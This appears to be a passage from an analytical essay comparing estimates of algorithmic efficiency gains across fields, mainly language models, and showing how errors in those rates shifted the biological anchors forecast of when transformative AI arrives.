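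Machine learning has moved faster than most of these. Hernandez and Brown found a halving time of 16 months for image recognition. They also found that a 2017 translation system matched one from 2014 with 61 times less training compute, which implies a halving time of about six months, though this is based on only two systems. Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate for image recognition, which Epoch AI summarises, is nine months. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 4 to 25 months, so it is consistent with Hernandez and Brown's 16 months.

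| Field | Period | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
| Linear programming | 1988 to 1995 | 8 months |
| Linear programming | 2001 to 2020 | 6 years |
| Mixed integer programming | 1996 to 2017 | 13 months |
| Mixed integer programming | 2001 to 2020 | 40 months |
| SAT solving | 1999 to 2019 | About 2 years |
| Image recognition, matching AlexNet | 2012 to 2019 | 16 months |
| Image recognition, fitted to many systems | 2012 to 2022 | 9 months (4 to 25) |
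| Translation | 2014 to 2017 | 6 months |
| Language models | 2012 to 2023 | 8 months (5 to 14) |

### How the language-model figure came about

The last row is the main result of Ho and colleagues. They collected the scores of more than 400 language models on three standard sets of text and could use 231 of them. The score is a loss, which is lower when the model gives more probability to the words that actually come next. They began with a scaling law that predicts loss from a model's size and the amount of text it learned from:

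loss = A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants to estimate from the data. Ho and colleagues then assumed that better algorithms work like a multiplier on N and D that grows at a steady rate every year. A model from 2023 would perform as if it were larger, and had read more, than a model from 2015 with the same N and D. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so its halving time T follows from those of the two inputs:

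1/T = 1/T_N + 1/T_D

If the parameters and the text needed each halved every 16 months, for example, the compute needed would halve every eight.

They tried about 90 versions of this model and chose between them by how well each predicted scores they had held back. The chosen version accounted for about 91 percent of the variation in those scores. Versions in which the exponents α and β changed over time, so that newer methods gain more from scale, did nearly as well, at 88 to 91 percent. The data were therefore not enough to tell whether a better algorithm saves the same share of compute at every scale, and much of the later disagreement is about this question.

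The best example of rates matching across fields is nine months for images and eight for language. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because overlapping groups of researchers produced both figures, with the same kind of model and over almost the same years. Both fields also used neural networks and shared many improvements. The match is some reason to expect similar rates across neural networks, but it gives little support for using a rate from a hand-written chess program.

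### Why estimates of the language-model rate disagree

Newer estimates for language models vary much more widely. In a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho found that published figures, including margins of error, range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. The next table lists several, including his own best guess, and converts each into a halving time.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute | Halving time |
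|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Predicting text, main training run only | 2.8-fold (1.8 to 5.3) | 8 months |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Score combined from 38 benchmarks | 6-fold (1 to 50) | 4.6 months |
| MIRI, 2025 | Cheapest model to reach each level, 2023 to 2025 | 16-fold to 60-fold | 2 to 3 months |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | All training compute (best guess) | 10-fold (2 to 50) | 3.6 months |
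| Gundlach | Algorithms only, same data and model size | 1.6-fold | 18 months |
| *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, 2026 | Core learning algorithms since 2018, after the transformer | 1.3-fold | 32 months |

Thin data explains part of the range. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, faced the problem that any one benchmark is useful for only a year or two before the best models score close to the maximum. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models into a single scale, on which each model has a capability and each benchmark a difficulty. They then assumed that:

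capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much a model gains from more compute, and b is the quality of its algorithms and data. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. With k at 0.168, matching that gain through compute alone would take exp(0.297/0.168), or about six, times as much compute. Better algorithms and data therefore cut the compute needed for the same performance about sixfold each year.

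The answer depends heavily on k, which Ho and colleagues could estimate only from three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. The first two families give savings of 5-fold and 4-fold a year. The third, Llama 3.1, has a lower k, which means that compute accounts for less of the progress and software for more, and the saving rises to 20-fold. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it. With confidence intervals included, the full range is 1-fold, which means no progress, to 50-fold. When they used the models with the best algorithms at each date instead of the most capable models, the central estimate rose to 9-fold, with a range of 3 to 40.

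The 2024 estimate assumes that all developers have equally good software at any given time, which is untrue. Anson Ho, who led the work, reports Parker Whitfill's criticism that this assumption could make the measured growth as much as nine times too fast.

The estimates also cover different kinds of progress. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, fits a trend to the models that each used less compute than any before them to reach a given level. It therefore measures progress in matching a level that an earlier model had reached. A developer who is catching up can use distillation, which means training a small model on the answers of a larger one. In an early example, DistilBERT kept 97 percent of the ability of the language model BERT and used about 3 percent of the training compute.

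Distillation is progress for anyone who wants to copy an existing model with less compute, but it is of little help in forecasting transformative AI. The first transformative system will have no stronger model to learn from, and the savings leave out the compute used to train the larger model. The rate in the forecasting formula should therefore probably be lower than MIRI's.

At the other end of the table, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* holds the training data and model size fixed, which leaves out the large gains from better data. Anson Ho points out that GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold yearly gain would imply a millionfold difference in efficiency between two designs that aren't very different. He attributes much of the measured gain to data, on which leading companies now spend billions of dollars, and to design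 changes whose advantage grows with scale, but he isn't sure that the two together are enough to explain it.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, goes further and argues that the eight-month figure mostly reflects scale. Its author thinks core algorithms have improved less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30 percent a year, excluding the transformer itself and one correction to how developers divided compute between model size and data. He says he wrote the essay quickly and is not an expert.

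The essay includes a useful check. In 2019 OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2. By Andrej Karpathy's account, his nanochat program now reaches the same score on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73. That is about 600 times cheaper over seven years, and the essay suggests how the gain might divide:

| Source of the saving | Factor | Halving time if this and the rows above count |
|---|---|---|
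| Better learning algorithms | 5 | 36 months |
| Code better fitted to the hardware | 2.5 | 23 months |
| Better training data | 8 | 13 months |
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | 9 months |

The factors are guesses, but they show how the same record can yield a halving time of three years or of nine months. Cheaper hardware clearly doesn't belong in algorithmic progress, because a forecast already counts it in the budget. Better data does belong, since it reduces the compute needed for a given ability. The second row is less clear. Suppose a company uses 60 percent of its chips' capacity, then buys more chips and falls to 40 percent because the larger number is harder to coordinate. If its engineers get back to 60 percent, they may describe that as a 1.5-fold efficiency gain. A forecast that counts all the new chips in the budget and then applies the 1.5-fold gain would count that gain twice.

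One comparison avoids most of these choices. OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b used about the same training compute as GPT-3, released five years earlier, but does much better on a broad multiple-choice test. Using the usual relationship between compute and scores on that test, Epoch AI calculated that the compute needed for a given score fell 2-fold to 5-fold a year. Given this and the other estimates, a rate of about threefold a year seems reasonable for forecasting, though the true rate could easily be half or twice as fast.

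The cost of running a finished model is the nearest equivalent of play-time compute in chess. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the efficiency of running models of a given quality improves about threefold a year, after adjusting for cheaper hardware. The February 2026 essay accepts this figure and attributes most of the improvement to distillation.

### What the biological anchors forecast got wrong

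Cotra's forecast put the median date for transformative AI in the 2050s. Davidson's 2023 version, which added AI systems that speed up research, moved it to 2043. In 2025 John Crox compared the assumptions in Davidson's model with Epoch AI's measurements, and Scott Alexander's 2026 review in Astral Codex Ten also applied the results to Cotra's forecast. The figures are yearly growth factors. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms.

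| Quantity | Assumed | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute in the largest training runs | About 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Effective compute | 3.6 | 10.7 |

The 2.8 is 3.6 divided by 1.3, and 3.6 appears in both columns by coincidence. Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and the price of compute, but didn't account for training runs getting longer. Their error on algorithmic progress accounts for about three-quarters of the shortfall in effective compute, measured on a logarithmic scale. After five years, that error alone would put the forecast 65-fold behind.

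Alexander describes the forecast as a matter of crossing about twelve orders of magnitude from 2020. The formula then gives a date for each combination of assumed and observed rates.

| Physical compute | Algorithmic progress | Years to cross the gap | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed | Assumed | 21.6 | 2042 |
| Observed | Assumed | 17.9 | 2038 |
| Assumed | Observed | 13.1 | 2033 |
| Observed | Observed | 11.7 | 2032 |

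Correcting algorithmic progress alone makes the forecast date more than eight years earlier, while correcting physical compute alone makes it less than four years earlier. This fits Alexander's view that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close to current opinion. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's full model, the model gave a date of 2030.

The comparison has weaknesses. The observed rate of 3.0 matches the 2024 estimate of Ho and colleagues, whose data run from 2012 to 2023. Most of that period came before Cotra's forecast, so the error seems to come more from lacking a good measurement of an existing trend than from failing to foresee a change after 2020. The 2030 date agrees with current opinion but can't yet be checked against events, since nobody has built a transformative system.

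*Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors*, a reply on LessWrong, disputes that one bad number explains the miss. Its author argues that progress sped up because developers let models use much more compute on each answer. Cotra's method has no term for that compute. GPT-5's training compute was at most about ten times GPT-4's, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the one before. A commenter replied that the change added about two years of progress but couldn't continue for long, because a model that thinks for long enough soon costs more than hiring a person.

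If a model scores higher because it uses more compute to answer questions, a measurement that counts only training compute will record the gain as algorithmic progress. The effect could be large. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists a 2025 analysis that found that reasoning models were as big an improvement as the transformer, at least on some benchmarks.

The LessWrong reply also objects to Cotra's estimates of the compute requirement. Alexander had defended them by arguing that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, leaving a plausible one in the middle. The reply compares this to an economist who averages the end of the world with the arrival of generous aliens and happens to get a sensible-looking result. The objection bears on the corrected forecast because the date of 2032 depends on the twelve orders of magnitude as much as on the rates, and nobody can check that figure yet.

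### How the game rates compare

An efficiency gain of threefold a year halves the compute needed every 7.6 months. In the next table, only the halving time varies. The gap is still twelve orders of magnitude, and physical compute grows at the observed 3.6-fold a year.

| Source of the rate | Halving time | Years to cross the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Dota 2, OpenAI Five to Rerun | 25 days | 2.4 |
| Go, AlphaGo Zero to AlphaZero | 4 months | 8.2 |
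| **Observed in language models** | **7.6 months** | **11.6** |
| Chess, Stockfish | 15 to 19 months | 15.1 to 16.1 |
| Image recognition, matching AlexNet | 16 months | 15.3 |
| Grace's six fields, as Christiano read them | 13 to 36 months | 14.4 to 18.3 |
| Cotra's forecast (1.3-fold a year) | 32 months | 17.9 |

For language models, Cotra's correction for narrow benchmarks moved her estimate in the wrong direction. She roughly doubled the raw figure of 16 months, but the observed figure was about eight months.

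The fast game rates would have produced the opposite error. A forecaster who used the Go figure would have put the closing of the gap more than three years too early, and one who used the Dota figure would have expected transformative AI in 2022. The long records of play-time compute gave rates that were too slow, and the short records of training compute gave rates that were too fast, so games didn't consistently overstate progress, contrary to what Cotra's argument implies.

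Even when the same kinds of compute are compared, efficiency has improved faster in some games than in language models and more slowly in others. The compute needed to train Go programs halved in four months, about twice as fast as for language models. The compute Stockfish needs during play halved in 15 to 19 months, less than half as fast as the cost of running a language model.

Game rates would still have been useful as a measure of uncertainty. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems, criticised Cotra for treating halving times as single fixed values, which made her forecast overconfident. Her model gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as today's median. A distribution of halving times from four months, the rate for Go, to 36 months, the slow end of Grace's range, would have included the observed rate and given early dates more weight.

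Grace's ratio, with gains from algorithms 50 to 100 percent as large as gains from hardware, would have done better than any of the halving times. Physical compute for AI training grew 3.6-fold a year, doubling every 6.5 months. At 50 to 100 percent of that rate, the halving time for algorithms would be 6.5 to 13 months, a range that includes the observed 7.6 months. Cotra assumed that gains from algorithms were only about a quarter of the growth in physical compute.

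Other fields also suggest that algorithms and hardware improve together. The two contributed about equally in SAT solving, and Epoch AI attributes about 45 percent of progress in image recognition to compute and 45 percent to algorithms. In language models, Ho and colleagues found in 2024 that compute had contributed somewhat more than algorithms. A link is plausible because the same investors pay for chips and researchers, and some methods only show their advantage on large machines. But nobody used the ratio to make a prediction in advance, and Grace compared algorithms with faster chips, whereas much of the growth in AI compute came from spending more money. The solver figures after 2001 also fit only partly. Hardware improved about 20-fold, or 4.3 doublings, while algorithms gained 3.2 doublings on linear programs, within Grace's range, and 5.6 on mixed integer programs, above it.

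Carrying over the returns to research effort would have required forecasting how fast that effort would grow. With Stockfish's r of 0.825, a halving time of 7.6 months implies that effort grew 3.8-fold a year. With image recognition's r of 1.4, it implies 2.2-fold a year. Both rates are conceivable given how quickly spending on AI rose, so the language-model record doesn't show which r was the better guide.

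The language-model rate is not the rate for a transformative system either. Text prediction and benchmark scores are also targets that large groups of researchers can aim at, so Cotra's concern applies to them as much as to image recognition. Anson Ho thinks developers' habit of training for benchmarks should make forecasters only slightly more sceptical of fast progress, because models do generalise to some extent. The combined benchmark score of Ho and colleagues also tracks performance on longer tasks, predicting METR's time horizons fairly well (R² = 0.85). But METR's tasks are scored automatically, and the evidence from open-ended research is much less encouraging.

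Cotra's original adjustment implies that only half to two-thirds of progress on benchmarks carries over. If so, a halving time of 7.6 months for language models becomes 11 to 15 months for a transformative model, and the gap takes about 14 to 15 years to close instead of 11.6. The adjustment made her forecast of language models worse, but it may still be right for the step from language models to transformative AI.
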